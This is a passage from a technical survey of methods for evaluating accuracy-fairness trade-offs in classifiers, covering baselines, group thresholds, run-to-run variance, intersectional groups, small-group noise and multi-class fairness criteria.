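violation = (1 − p) · V₀

error = (1 − p) · E₀ + p · E_maj

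Both are linear in p, so sweeping p from 0 to 1 draws a straight line from the original model to the constant one. Eliminating p gives the error at any violation V:

error = E₀ + (E_maj − E₀) · (1 − V / V₀)

On Adult, a model trained for accuracy has an error near 15% and a demographic parity difference near 0.17, while the majority label is wrong for about 25% of people. Randomly replacing the model's predictions with the majority label with probability p = 0.5 halves the violation to 0.085 and raises the error to 20%. A method with a higher error at that violation is worse than random replacement.

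The same line applies to the conditional L-infinity violation and to rate differences among people with the same true label, but not to the rate ratio. Random replacement shrinks both groups' rates by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change for any p below 1. The baseline is therefore not a useful standard for papers that report ratios.

The baseline is easy to beat only under good conditions. When Lowy and colleagues hid 90% of the gender entries in the Adult dataset, the methods competing with FERMI beat the baseline only narrowly.

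Software engineering researchers use nearly the same baseline under the name Fairea, which Hort and colleagues proposed in 2021. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that Fairea replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the majority class, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and connects the resulting points. A method that reduces bias but lowers performance makes a "good" trade-off if it lies on the better side of this line and a "poor" one otherwise. The other three categories are for methods that improve both performance and fairness, worsen both, or improve performance while increasing bias. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) still uses this classification.

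Defrance and colleagues describe Fairea as flipping outcomes at random and call it a baseline for the "worst possible" trade-off. Literally flipping outcomes would give a baseline much easier to beat than replacing them. Flipping each of a model's decisions with probability p multiplies the gap between groups by 1 − 2p. Halving the gap on Adult would take p = 0.25 and raise the error from 15% to 32.5%. Papers should therefore state which procedure they used.

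Even replacement changes more predictions than necessary, because it changes them in both groups. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women, two thirds of the people are men, and 73% of the men it selects do have a high income. Rejecting about a third of the selected men at random would halve the gap without changing any predictions for women. This changes the prediction for 5.7% of all people and raises the error by about 2.6 points instead of 5. Rejecting the men with the lowest scores, which is the same as setting a higher threshold for men, would raise the error even less.

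### Group thresholds as the baseline to beat

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether any training method improves on such thresholds. They argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. First, methods often started from different underlying models, so an apparent gain in fairness could come from a better classifier. Second, most training methods leave some violation, but researchers usually set thresholds to remove it completely, which reduces accuracy more. They therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted violation of equalized odds.

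"Unprocessing" a trained model means keeping its scores but choosing new group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no limit on the fairness violation. This roughly undoes any fairness constraint the model was trained under. Once all models are unconstrained, their accuracies can be compared directly, even if the underlying models differ.

Cruz and Hardt paired four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. The possible pairings, plus the four models without a fairness method, made 20 algorithms. They trained each algorithm 50 times per dataset with different randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per dataset. There were 11 datasets: five prediction tasks from US census data, each in one version with four racial groups and another with two, and one medical survey. In total, they trained 11,000 models.

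For each dataset, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set of 20%, and select the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Set group thresholds for that single model at every permitted violation, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

The selected model's curve matched or beat every other model on every dataset, within 95% confidence intervals. In the main experiment with four groups, the selected model always used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. On three of the five census tasks, it had been trained with a fairness method, whose constraint unprocessing then removed. Cruz and Hardt conclude that in these cases the fairness method helped by finding more accurate scores. Their result is therefore about the most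 accurate model one can find with any training method, and a lender who doesn't try fairness methods may miss that model.

Theory partly explains the result. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that thresholds are close to optimal for equalized odds if the underlying scores are close to the best possible predictions in squared loss. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables of census data. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which thresholds do worse, but no such case appeared among the 11,000 models. The medical survey, which was much smaller than the census datasets, gave wide confidence intervals and so was a weaker test of the claim.

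This does not refute FERMI's results on Adult, because Cruz and Hardt did not test FERMI. Lowy and colleagues report that FERMI dominates the post-processing methods they tried, but they used logistic regression, whose scores may be far from the best possible. Someone who can use any model for tabular data should want to see FERMI compared with group thresholds on gradient boosting, not only with other methods on logistic regression.

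The evidence is more mixed outside tabular data. Sakata and Fukuchi compared FairBayes, which sets group thresholds for demographic parity, with the in-processing methods FairBiNN and EPO. FairBayes had a higher hypervolume than both on Adult (0.785, against 0.755 and 0.724) but a lower one than both on UTKFace (0.820, against 0.888 and 0.846). It also had the lowest hypervolume of the three on COMPAS, which is tabular but small. However, FairBayes had the lowest inverted hypervolume of the three on all four datasets. Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess FairBiNN and EPO, so we cannot tell whether these methods handled the trade-off better or just learned better scores.

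The main practical objection is still that group thresholds require the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Rychener and colleagues say that where the law forbids discrimination by an attribute, one should look for classifiers that don't use it. For a lender under such a law, Cruz and Hardt's curve shows what would be possible with information the lender isn't allowed to use.

Some post-processing methods avoid this requirement. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) covers an attribute-blind setting, where the method uses predictions of a person's group. Models that could use the real attribute were generally more accurate and, in most cases, also fairer after post-processing. *CAFP* (2026) queries the model once with each value of the attribute and averages the two predictions. This needs no group label for the applicant, but it has no fairness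 setting to vary, so it yields one point instead of an accuracy-fairness curve. It also leaves in place any features that stand in for the attribute.

A comparison should state which methods use the sensitive attribute at prediction time and rank them separately from those that don't. Otherwise, a method that works without the attribute may look inefficient only because it solves a harder problem.

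### Selecting models and sharing out the tuning

Researchers choose among many training runs to draw each curve, and they must not make those choices on the test data. Suppose 50 runs of a method have violations that vary by chance around 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the 50 will average about 0.03. Reporting that run's test score would overstate the method's fairness, because the luck will not recur on new people. Selecting the run on validation data and then measuring it on test data, as Cruz and Hardt did, removes the part of the luck that comes from which people are in the test set.

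The selection rule should also be the same for every method. Sakata and Fukuchi selected GFB and FairBayes by hypervolume on the validation data, but selected EPO by a weighted loss and YOTO by its ordinary validation loss. They explain that computing a validation hypervolume for YOTO after every pass through the data would take too much computation. That is reasonable, but using different rules gives an advantage to the methods selected on the same quantity that the results table reports.

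Tuning can affect results more than the choice of method does. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested seven in-processing methods on seven tabular datasets, varying the batch size, learning rate, network architecture, random seed and fairness weight. On Adult, no method was consistently and significantly better than the others. A method based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion did best under the default settings of FFB, an earlier benchmark, but penalising the rate difference directly did as well or better under other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that had not stood out before scored well on fairness.

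When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best models from each method's whole search, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. All seven were competitive on German, a small credit dataset. A paper that tunes its own method carefully and runs the others at default settings can therefore make its method look clearly better when it isn't.

An equal tuning budget can mean an equal number of runs or equal computing time. Cruz and Hardt gave each algorithm 50 runs, but the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long per run as plain gradient boosting. With equal computing time, it would have had far fewer runs. Equal runs therefore favoured the fairness methods in Cruz and Hardt's study, which makes the success of thresholds more convincing. In a paper that proposes a new method that is slow to train, the same rule would favour the proposed method.

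If tuned methods tie on accuracy and fairness, other properties can decide between them. Ganesh and colleagues found that training on a large census dataset took 6 minutes 50 seconds with the rate-difference penalty and about 10 minutes with the Hilbert–Schmidt method. They also measured the share of people whose predictions differ between models of similar accuracy. On the Adult dataset, this share was 17% for plain training, 30% for the rate-difference penalty and 47% for adversarial debiasing.

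### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same code with different random seeds can differ more in fairness than two methods do. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks 50 times per setting. The main task was to predict income from census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The violation of equalized odds varied widely between runs, while the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, barely changed. The variation persisted when they trained with three bias-mitigation methods.

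Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples. Runs with the same order but different starting weights had almost the same fairness at each epoch (pass through the data), with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when the starting weights were the same and the order differed. The last few updates had the most influence. Predictions were least stable for small groups. Among high-earning women, the smallest group in the data, the share whose prediction changed late in training was almost twice that of any other group.

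Because the most recent updates matter so much, fairness also jumps from one epoch to the next within a single run. The spread across late epochs of one run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs, so the 2023 study proposes measuring variation from one run's checkpoints, which takes far less computation. Stopping an epoch earlier or later can change the violation considerably without visibly affecting performance, so it is easy to report a model that is fair by chance. In one experiment, a single extra epoch with a rearranged data order made an ordinary model about as fair as those produced by established mitigation methods. A comparison should therefore fix its stopping rule in advance.

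If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, two runs of equally fair methods will differ by more than about 2.77σ only one time in twenty, so smaller differences could easily be chance. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this rule to speech recognition models. For a normalised gap between ethnic groups, σ was 0.108, which put the threshold for comparing two single-run systems at about 0.30. For differences between accents, each system would need 94 seeds, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train". These figures are rough because they come from only six runs. On tabular data, if σ were 0.01, the threshold would be 0.028 for two single runs and about 0.012 for two averages of five runs.

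The choice of test data also adds noise. With the invented rates of 25% for men and 8% for women, and the roughly 16,000 people in Adult's test set, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.006. A model with no true gap would still show an average absolute difference of nearly 0.005, so differences of that size at the fair end of a curve are not evidence that one method is better.

Chen and colleagues accounted for both sources of noise. They reshuffled and resplit the data 50 times for each combination of task, model and method, and tested the differences for statistical significance. Across the 17 methods, fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, while both fairness and performance got worse in 25%. The most successful method came first in only 30% of cases. Because the 50 splits reuse the same records, their results are not independent, and the tests probably overstate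 certainty about new data.

Reporting differences seed by seed helps when there are few runs. Sakata and Fukuchi ran each method five times. On COMPAS, EPO's average hypervolume was 0.003 higher than GFB's, but the middle half of the seed-by-seed differences ranged from 0.041 in EPO's favour to 0.055 in GFB's, so these runs don't show which method is better on that dataset.

### Which labels accuracy is scored on

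The comparisons described so far count error on the recorded labels against a method, which can be misleading if those labels are biased. Rychener and colleagues give an example in which a fairness constraint raises the measured error but lowers the true error.

There are two groups of equal size and one feature X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups. The true label depends only on X. The recorded label is correct on average for group 1, but in group 2 it shows people with X = 1 succeeding far less often than they actually do.

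| Group | X | Chance that the true label is 1 | Chance that the recorded label is 1 | Unconstrained prediction | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The unconstrained predictor is the most accurate one for the recorded labels, and it never selects anyone from group 2. The fair predictor is the most accurate one that satisfies demographic parity, and it simply follows X. The two differ only in the last row, which covers a quarter of the people. On the recorded labels, the fair predictor is wrong for 60% of them and the unconstrained one for 40%. On the true labels, the shares are 30% and 70%. Over the whole population, the errors are:

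| Predictor | Error on recorded labels | Error on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fair | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A trade-off plot based on the recorded labels would show fairness lowering accuracy by 5 points, although it raises accuracy on the true labels by 10. The example assumes that group membership has no bearing on the true label once the features are known. Rychener and colleagues stress that fairness constraints do not always improve accuracy on the true target. If the recorded labels in the example were correct, the loss of 5 points would be real.

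The recorded data look the same in both cases, so testing on them cannot show which case applies. Telling the cases apart requires outside knowledge of how the labels arose, or a second set of labels that people have reason to trust more. Few datasets include a second set, but Defrance and colleagues benchmarked methods on one that does.

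## Several sensitive attributes at once

Most of the examples so far compare two groups defined by one attribute. A real lender's applicants differ in sex, race, age and marital status at once, so measuring a violation requires first deciding which sets of people count as groups. That choice can change a model's measured violation from zero to 0.40 while every loan decision stays the same.

### Ways of forming the groups

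Suppose a dataset records sex with two values and race with four. Defrance and colleagues describe several formats in which a fairness method can receive this information:

| Format | Groups compared | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | White people and everyone else | 2 |
| Categorical | Each of the four races | 4 |
| Parallel | The two sexes, and separately the four races | 6 |
| Intersectional | Every combination of sex and race | 8 |

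With d two-valued attributes, the parallel format has 2d groups and the intersectional format has 2^d. For 18 attributes, that means 36 parallel groups or 262,144 intersectional groups.

The intersectional format is the stricter of these two. If every combination has the same approval rate, then women as a whole have that rate too, because their rate is an average over black women, white women and so on. For the same reason, the conditional L-infinity violation over combinations is never smaller than the violation over single attributes, and it can be much larger.

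### Fair by sex and by race, but not by both

Here is an invented model's record on 1,000 loan applicants:

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 230 of 500 (46%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |
| Women | 145 of 250 (58%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 375 of 750 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

In the parallel format the violation is zero, since men, women, white people and black people all have an approval rate of 50%. In the intersectional format it is 0.40, because the model approves only 10% of black women.

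Black women receive 20 fewer loans than they would at the overall rate. To keep the rates for black people and for women at 50%, black men and white women must each receive 20 more, and white men 20 fewer. A difference of 20 loans is 4 percentage points for the 500 white men but 40 points for the 50 black women. In any two-by-two table where the groups for each attribute have equal rates, as here, the smallest combination has the largest percentage gap.

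*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. In its example, the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, and the model approves all black men and white women and nobody else. Each race and each sex then has an approval rate of 50%, but each combination has a rate of either 0% or 100%.

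One cannot solve the problem by demanding equal rates for every conceivable set of people. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. They therefore consider only groups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can pick out. Even then, checking the groups one by one takes too long when there are many attributes, and they prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case. Their practical algorithm relies on a fast approximate search and alternates between two steps:

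1. An "auditor" searches for the group with the largest violation under the models trained so far.
2. A "learner" trains a new model that balances error against unfairness to all the groups found so far.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether gerrymandering occurs with real data. They used four datasets with 396 to 2,053 records and 3 to 18 protected attributes. They trained models with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, equalising false positive rates (the share of people with a negative true label whom the model labels positive) across the groups of each attribute separately. When they ran the auditor on these models, it often found substantial violations in subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. Their own algorithm removed much of this unfairness with a mild loss of accuracy. They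 measured everything on the training data, so the study shows that gerrymandering arises in training but not how well their algorithm works for new people.

### What merging races hides

The same cancellation can happen within a single attribute. Suppose 80% of applicants are white and the model approves half of them. Two other groups each make up 10% of applicants and have approval rates of 30% and 70%. If race is coded as white and non-white, both categories have an approval rate of 50%, so the violation is zero. If the three groups are coded separately, the violation is 0.20.

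Defrance and colleagues describe the milder and probably more common case, in which the merged "disadvantaged" group includes some people whom the model hardly disadvantages. These people's better results make the bias against the rest of the group look smaller than it is.

One of FERMI's experiments uses such a merged group. Lowy and colleagues trained neural networks to detect toxic comments on social media, with religion as the sensitive attribute. They put Christians in one group and Muslims and Jews in the other, then measured the gap in false positive rates. A method could close that gap by raising the rate for one of the merged religions and lowering it for the other.

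The format also affects which methods can be used. Nine of the ten methods in the benchmark by Defrance and colleagues accept any number of categories, so they can handle combinations of attributes. Only the two penalties from the *FAIRRET* framework accept several attributes in parallel. This is partly a limit of the code, since Kearns and colleagues ran the reductions method with separate constraints for each attribute. Defrance and colleagues score every method in all the formats, and train it for the format being scored when its code allows.

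### Maximum, mean or size-weighted

With more than two groups, a metric also has to combine many deviations into one number. Let d_s be the absolute difference between group s's approval rate and the overall rate. For the four combinations of sex and race in the table of 1,000 applicants, d_s is 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.40.

| Aggregate | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max d_s | 0.40 |
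| Mean | (1/k) · Σ d_s, for k groups | 0.155 |
| Size-weighted mean | Σ p_s · d_s | 0.08 |
| Largest size-weighted deviation | max p_s · d_s | 0.02 |

A limit on the maximum protects every group equally, however small. But the maximum depends only on the worst-off or best-off group, so a model that treats one group badly gets the same score as one that treats ten groups just as badly.

The mean counts each group once, which makes it easy to manipulate. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this objection to a paper that measured average violations. Someone who wants to discriminate against one group can lower the average by dividing the rest of the population into many well-treated subgroups. In the example, splitting each of the other three groups into ten parts with unchanged rates lowers the mean from 0.155 to 0.084, but black women are no better off.

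The size-weighted mean resists this trick, but a group that makes up 1% of the data can add at most 0.01 to it. Limiting this mean therefore mainly protects large groups, as limiting ERMI does.

Kearns and colleagues limit the largest size-weighted deviation, which for demographic parity is the joint L-infinity violation. For false positive rates, the weight is the share of people who belong to the group and have a negative label. A group whose weight is below the limit cannot violate it, however the model classifies its members. In their experiments, the limit ranged from 0 to 0.03. At a limit of 0.02, the model that approves 10% of black women would pass.

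When a paper applies size weighting only to the finest combinations of attributes, its models will also seem to become fairer with every attribute it adds. Suppose two equal groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%, so the largest size-weighted deviation is 0.05. If three more yes-or-no attributes, all unrelated to approval, split each group into eight equal parts, the largest size-weighted deviation over the 16 combinations is only about 0.006, although the model treats everyone as before. Kearns and colleagues avoid this effect because their auditor searches large groups such as "women" as well as narrow ones.

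Training penalties also combine violations across groups. Buyl and colleagues offer one penalty that adds up the violations with a norm and another that approximates their maximum, because evaluations often report only the maximum. In such evaluations, a method trained on a sum is at a disadvantage against one trained on the maximum.

### Small groups and chance

Taking the maximum over many small groups produces large measured violations even when the true rates are all equal. Suppose there are 20 groups of 25 people, and a model approves each person with probability 0.5 regardless of group. Each observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 25) = 0.1. On average, the highest of the 20 rates is about 0.68 and the lowest about 0.32, and the measured rate difference is 0.37. The ratio between those two rates is about 0.47, far below the 0.80 threshold of the US 80% rule.

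Dividing a fixed number of people more finely makes this worse for two reasons. Smaller groups have noisier rates, and more groups give more chances of an extreme one. For 500 people who all have a true approval rate of 0.5, the average measured difference grows as follows:

| Groups | People per group | Average gap between highest and lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.12 |
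| 20 | 25 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.98 |

ERMI has a similar problem. Even if predictions and groups are independent, ERMI computed on N records averages about (k − 1)(m − 1) / N for k groups and m outcomes. For 20 groups of 25 people and a yes-or-no decision, that is 0.038. This is almost as large as the true ERMI of 0.04 for Model A from the discussion of violation metrics, which approves 60% of one half of the applicants and 40% of the other.

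This noise affects some methods more than others, because rates near 0 or 1 vary less. A model that approves each person with probability 0.05 would show an average gap of about 0.14 over the same 20 groups, compared with 0.37 for a model that approves each person with probability 0.5. Neither model discriminates, but the first looks much fairer because it approves almost nobody. A comparison can therefore favor methods that push the model towards a constant prediction.

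One remedy is to measure the variance of the group rates and subtract the part that chance explains. Lum, Zhang and Bower proposed a correction of this kind in 2022, in *De-biasing "Bias" Measurement*. For approval rates r̂_s in groups of n_s people, with r̄ as the mean of the k group rates, the corrected variance is

Σ (r̂_s − r̄)² / (k − 1) − (1/k) · Σ r̂_s · (1 − r̂_s) / (n_s − 1)

In the example with 20 groups, both terms average 0.01, so the corrected variance is zero on average, but its standard deviation across samples is about 0.003. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across groups, they would add only 0.0025 to the variance, so 500 people are too few to detect such differences reliably. The formula also fails when a group has only one person, because it divides by zero.

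Another remedy is to keep the metric but compare its value with the values that chance alone produces. These can be estimated by shuffling the group labels among the records many times and recomputing the violation each time. For equalized odds, the group labels must be shuffled only among people with the same true label. In the example with 20 groups, about 5% of shuffles would give a rate difference above 0.50, so any smaller gap is weak evidence of unfairness.

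Size weighting also reduces noise. Kearns and colleagues note that the number of records needed to estimate 2^d averages to within ε grows only in proportion to d/ε². But these are averages over the whole dataset, so a tiny group contributes almost nothing to them, and the approval rate within that group remains as uncertain as before. A size-weighted metric is barely affected by how a group of five people is treated, while an unweighted metric mostly reflects chance for a group that small.

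### FERMI on Communities and Crime

Lowy and colleagues' main evidence that FERMI can handle many attributes comes from the Communities and Crime dataset. Each of its 1,994 records describes a US community, not a person. The task is to predict the level of violent crime, which they divided into high, medium and low. The 18 sensitive attributes are binary and concern race, so a "group" is a set of communities with the same racial profile.

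They ran experiments with every number of these attributes from 1 to 18, treating every combination as a group. Each method trained a linear model. For FERMI, they varied the fairness weight, the learning rate (from 0.0005 to 0.01) and the number of iterations (from 50 to 200). They plotted test error against the number of attributes at fixed levels of violation, and the strictest level they mention is 0.02. One set of plots used the conditional L-infinity violation of demographic parity, and another used that of equal opportunity.

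The baselines were the methods of Mary and colleagues and Baharlouei and colleagues, plus a method by Cho, Hwang and Suh that estimates the distribution of predictions with smooth kernels. Lowy and colleagues extended the released code for the last two methods to more than two classes. They list two other methods as able to handle this setting but did not include them in the plots.

FERMI had the lowest test error. Its lead was largest with many attributes and strict limits on the violation. The method of Mary and colleagues came second. The 2021 version of the paper compared FERMI only with the other two baselines, from Baharlouei and colleagues and from Cho and colleagues. Of these two, the Baharlouei method did better when there were few groups and the Cho method did better when there were many.

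Lowy and colleagues suggest that FERMI beat Mary and colleagues' method, which has the same population objective, because of its empirical formulation and its unbiased stochastic gradients. But elsewhere in the paper they say that the methods in this experiment used the full dataset at every step. If so, minibatch bias cannot explain the difference in results.

The larger problem is the number of groups. With 11 attributes there are already 2,048 combinations, more than there are records. With 18, more than 99% of the combinations are empty (at least 260,150 of 262,144). Even with few attributes, some groups are small. Lowy and colleagues report that the largest group is more than 100 times the size of the smallest for 3 to 18 attributes, so with three attributes the smallest of the eight groups has fewer than 20 communities. If the model assigns one of the labels to about a third of communities,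 the rate in a group of 19 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a violation of 0.02 on those communities would be weak evidence about others like them.

An empty group has no prediction rate, and the definition that Lowy and colleagues give for the conditional L-infinity violation assumes that every group has a share above zero. The paper's definitions and its account of the experiment don't settle how they treated empty groups or groups with one record, or whether they scored hard or soft predictions. The meaning of a violation of 0.02 at 18 attributes depends heavily on these choices:

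| Possible procedure | What a violation of 0.02 would require |
|---|---|
| Skip empty groups and use hard predictions | Any community alone in its group gets a label that the model gives to at least 98% of communities |
| Skip empty groups and use probabilities | Any community alone in its group has probabilities within 0.02 of the average |
| Drop all groups below some minimum size | Nothing for communities with rare combinations |

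Under the first procedure, the model would give nearly everyone the same label. If the three classes were equally common, its error would be at least about 65%. Under the second, the model could still make useful predictions. It might give one community probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for the three levels of crime, and another 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so the two would get different labels even though their probabilities barely differ. Under the third, adding attributes could make the test easier, because more communities would fall into groups that the metric leaves out. A reader would have to trace the calculation in the released code to know which procedure was used for the plots.

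The training penalty also changes its meaning when groups become this small. If every record had its own combination of attributes, empirical ERMI would reduce to

Σ Var(F_j) / mean(F_j), summed over the classes j

where F_j is the model's probability for class j and both the variance and the mean run over all records. This formula no longer involves the sensitive attributes. The penalty would simply discourage the model from giving different communities different predictions. Real groups in this dataset are not all that small, but each added attribute moves the penalty in this direction. It would also raise the test error, as Lowy and colleagues observed, though they attribute the rise to a stricter fairness requirement.

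ERMI's guarantee doesn't help either, because its bound includes a factor of 1/p_min, which is about 2,000 for a group with one record. In the 2021 version, Lowy and colleagues acknowledged that the data needed to estimate the penalty grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and hoped that the stochastic algorithm would remedy this. But a stochastic algorithm only reduces the computation in each training step and cannot supply records for empty groups.

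The plots may still show that FERMI lowers its objective more effectively than the baselines lower theirs, if the same code scored every method. The results for one or two attributes are the most informative about fairness. With 18 attributes, the experiment is not good evidence that FERMI treats intersectional groups fairly, because almost none of these groups have enough members in the dataset to check. One reviewer of the NeurIPS paper similarly complained that the paper pointed out how often intersectional groups are empty but did not solve the problem.

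### Age and other continuous attributes

Age has no natural groups, so researchers usually cut it into bins. Defrance and colleagues use two bins because, they say, many methods have compatibility constraints. The position of the cut can matter as much as the number of bins. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants aged 30, 45 and 60, and approves 30%, 60% and 30% of them. A cut at 40 gives approval rates of 30% and 45%. A cut that puts half of the 45-year-olds in each bin gives both bins a rate of 40%, so the measured violation is zero.

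More bins would reveal the pattern, but each would contain fewer people. Dividing 500 applicants into 20 age bins of 25 recreates the example in which chance alone gave an average gap of 0.37. Where a law sets an age limit, that limit is the obvious bin boundary. Otherwise, a comparison should show that its ranking of methods does not depend on the choice of bins.

Buyl and colleagues avoid bins by putting the attribute's numerical value directly into the formula for a group's approval rate. For a yes-or-no attribute, the approval rate of the group with S = 1 is E[S · Ŷ] / E[S]. If S is age in years, the same expression is a weighted approval rate in which a 60-year-old counts twice as much as a 30-year-old. Their criterion requires it to equal the overall rate:

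E[S · Ŷ] / E[S] = E[Ŷ]

This holds exactly when age and approval have zero covariance, so the criterion, like Pearson correlation, detects only linear dependence. In the example, the weighted rate is (30 · 0.3 + 45 · 0.6 + 60 · 0.3) / 135 = 0.40, which equals the overall rate, so the measured violation is zero. Buyl and colleagues themselves call this a weaker form of fairness.

The size of the violation also depends on where the age scale starts. If approval rates were 30%, 40% and 50% at ages 30, 45 and 60, the relative violation would be 0.056 with age counted from birth. Counting age from 18 would raise it to 0.093 for the same decisions. Papers that use this measure therefore need to state how they code the attribute.

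Numerical values also help when group membership is uncertain. If the lender has only an estimated probability that an applicant is a woman, it can set S to that probability. Buyl and colleagues also suggest letting people state how strongly they identify with a group.

*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* detects curved patterns without bins by estimating the average prediction at each age from people of similar age, then averaging its absolute distance from the overall mean. In the example with approval rates of 30%, 60% and 30%, the result is 0.13. Rényi correlation would detect the pattern too. Both measures require choosing how widely to smooth over neighbouring ages, which involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin width. Wide smoothing can hide a disadvantaged age range, while narrow smoothing estimates each average from only a few people.

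## Targets with more than two values

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a lender can refuse an applicant, offer a small loan or offer a full loan, and the true label Y is the largest loan the applicant would repay (none, small or full). Each fairness criterion must then cover three outcomes. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the extension to several classes an open challenge, with no universally accepted definition of the loss.

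### The criteria for m classes

Demographic parity still means independence, so each of the m classes must have the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = j | S = s) = P(Ŷ = j), for every class j and group s

With two classes, equal approval rates imply equal refusal rates, so one comparison is enough. With three classes it isn't, as these invented decisions show:

| | Refusal | Small loan | Full loan |
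|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

There is no gap between the groups if we compare refusals with all other outcomes. Under the full definition, the gap is 0.30, because group 1 gets more of the full loans and group 2 gets more of the small ones.

Equalized odds concerns the confusion matrix, which has a row for each true label and a column for each prediction. A row shows how the model's predictions for people with that label divide among the classes. Equalized odds requires each row to be the same in every group:

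P(Ŷ = j | Y = c, S = s) = P(Ŷ = j | Y = c), for all classes j and c and every group s

In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) stress that fairness requires the same pattern of mistakes across groups, as well as equal accuracy on each class.

Equal opportunity has two competing versions. Lowy and colleagues let the user choose a set of advantaged classes and require equal rows for the true labels in that set. For the lender, the set might contain "small" and "full". *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares only the share of correct predictions, but for every class. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) calls the second version "diagonal equality" and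 argues that binary equal opportunity doesn't extend directly to more classes.

With two classes, the share of correct predictions for a label fixes the share predicted as the other class, so the two versions agree on that label. With three, they can disagree because the wrong predictions can be split differently between the other two classes. Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of the people who would repay a full loan get one. The lender refuses the other 30% in group 1 but offers small loans to the other 30% in group 2. For that label, Zhang and colleagues' version gives no violation, while Lowy and colleagues' version gives a gap of 0.30.

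### What one-against-the-rest checks miss

A common shortcut is to pick one class, merge the others into one and apply a binary metric. For demographic parity, repeating this for every class is enough, because the largest of the m gaps is the gap in the full definition. For equalized odds, repeating it for every class can still miss a violation.

Suppose each group has 100 people with each true label, and the model decides as follows:

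| Would repay | Group 1: refusal / small / full | Group 2: refusal / small / full |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 / 30 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 30 |
| A small loan | 0 / 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| A full loan | 30 / 0 / 70 | 0 / 30 / 70 |

In both groups, 70% of the people who would repay a full loan get one, and so do 15% of everyone else. The same two percentages hold for refusals and small loans, so all three checks show zero violation. The groups also have equal accuracy and equal shares of each decision. But when the model misclassifies people who would repay a full loan, it refuses them in group 1 and offers them small loans in group 2. Under the full definition, the gap is 0.30 in every row.

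Grazioso and colleagues measured how much such checks miss on real data. They divided the people in Adult into three classes by income and education, trained random forests and measured the gaps between men and women:

| Comparison | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and low education against the rest | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Low income and high education against the rest | 0.323 | 0.334 |
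| High income against the rest | 0.274 | 0.178 |
| Full three-class definition | 0.323 | 0.334 |

An auditor who checked only the first class would think that the model nearly satisfied demographic parity. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that one-against-the-rest checks are unreliable. That is true of a single check, but here the largest of the three checks matched the full definition on both criteria.

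The two results did not match on a dataset of students who drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, with groups formed from gender and international status. The largest demographic parity gap was 0.41 in the separate checks and 0.48 under the full definition. The difference must arise because Grazioso and colleagues averaged each score over ten test folds, and the class with the largest gap evidently changed from fold to fold. Taking the largest gap within each fold before averaging would have given 0.48 for both. A paper should therefore state whether it averages before or after taking the maximum.

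When groups have different shares of each label, a two-class model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its predictions carry no information about the label. Grazioso and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, an informative model can also satisfy both, under strict conditions. For example, suppose half of each group would repay nothing, and most of the rest would repay a full loan in group 1 but a small loan in group 2. A model satisfies both criteria if it correctly identifies who would repay something and predicts a small or full loan for each of them with equal probability.

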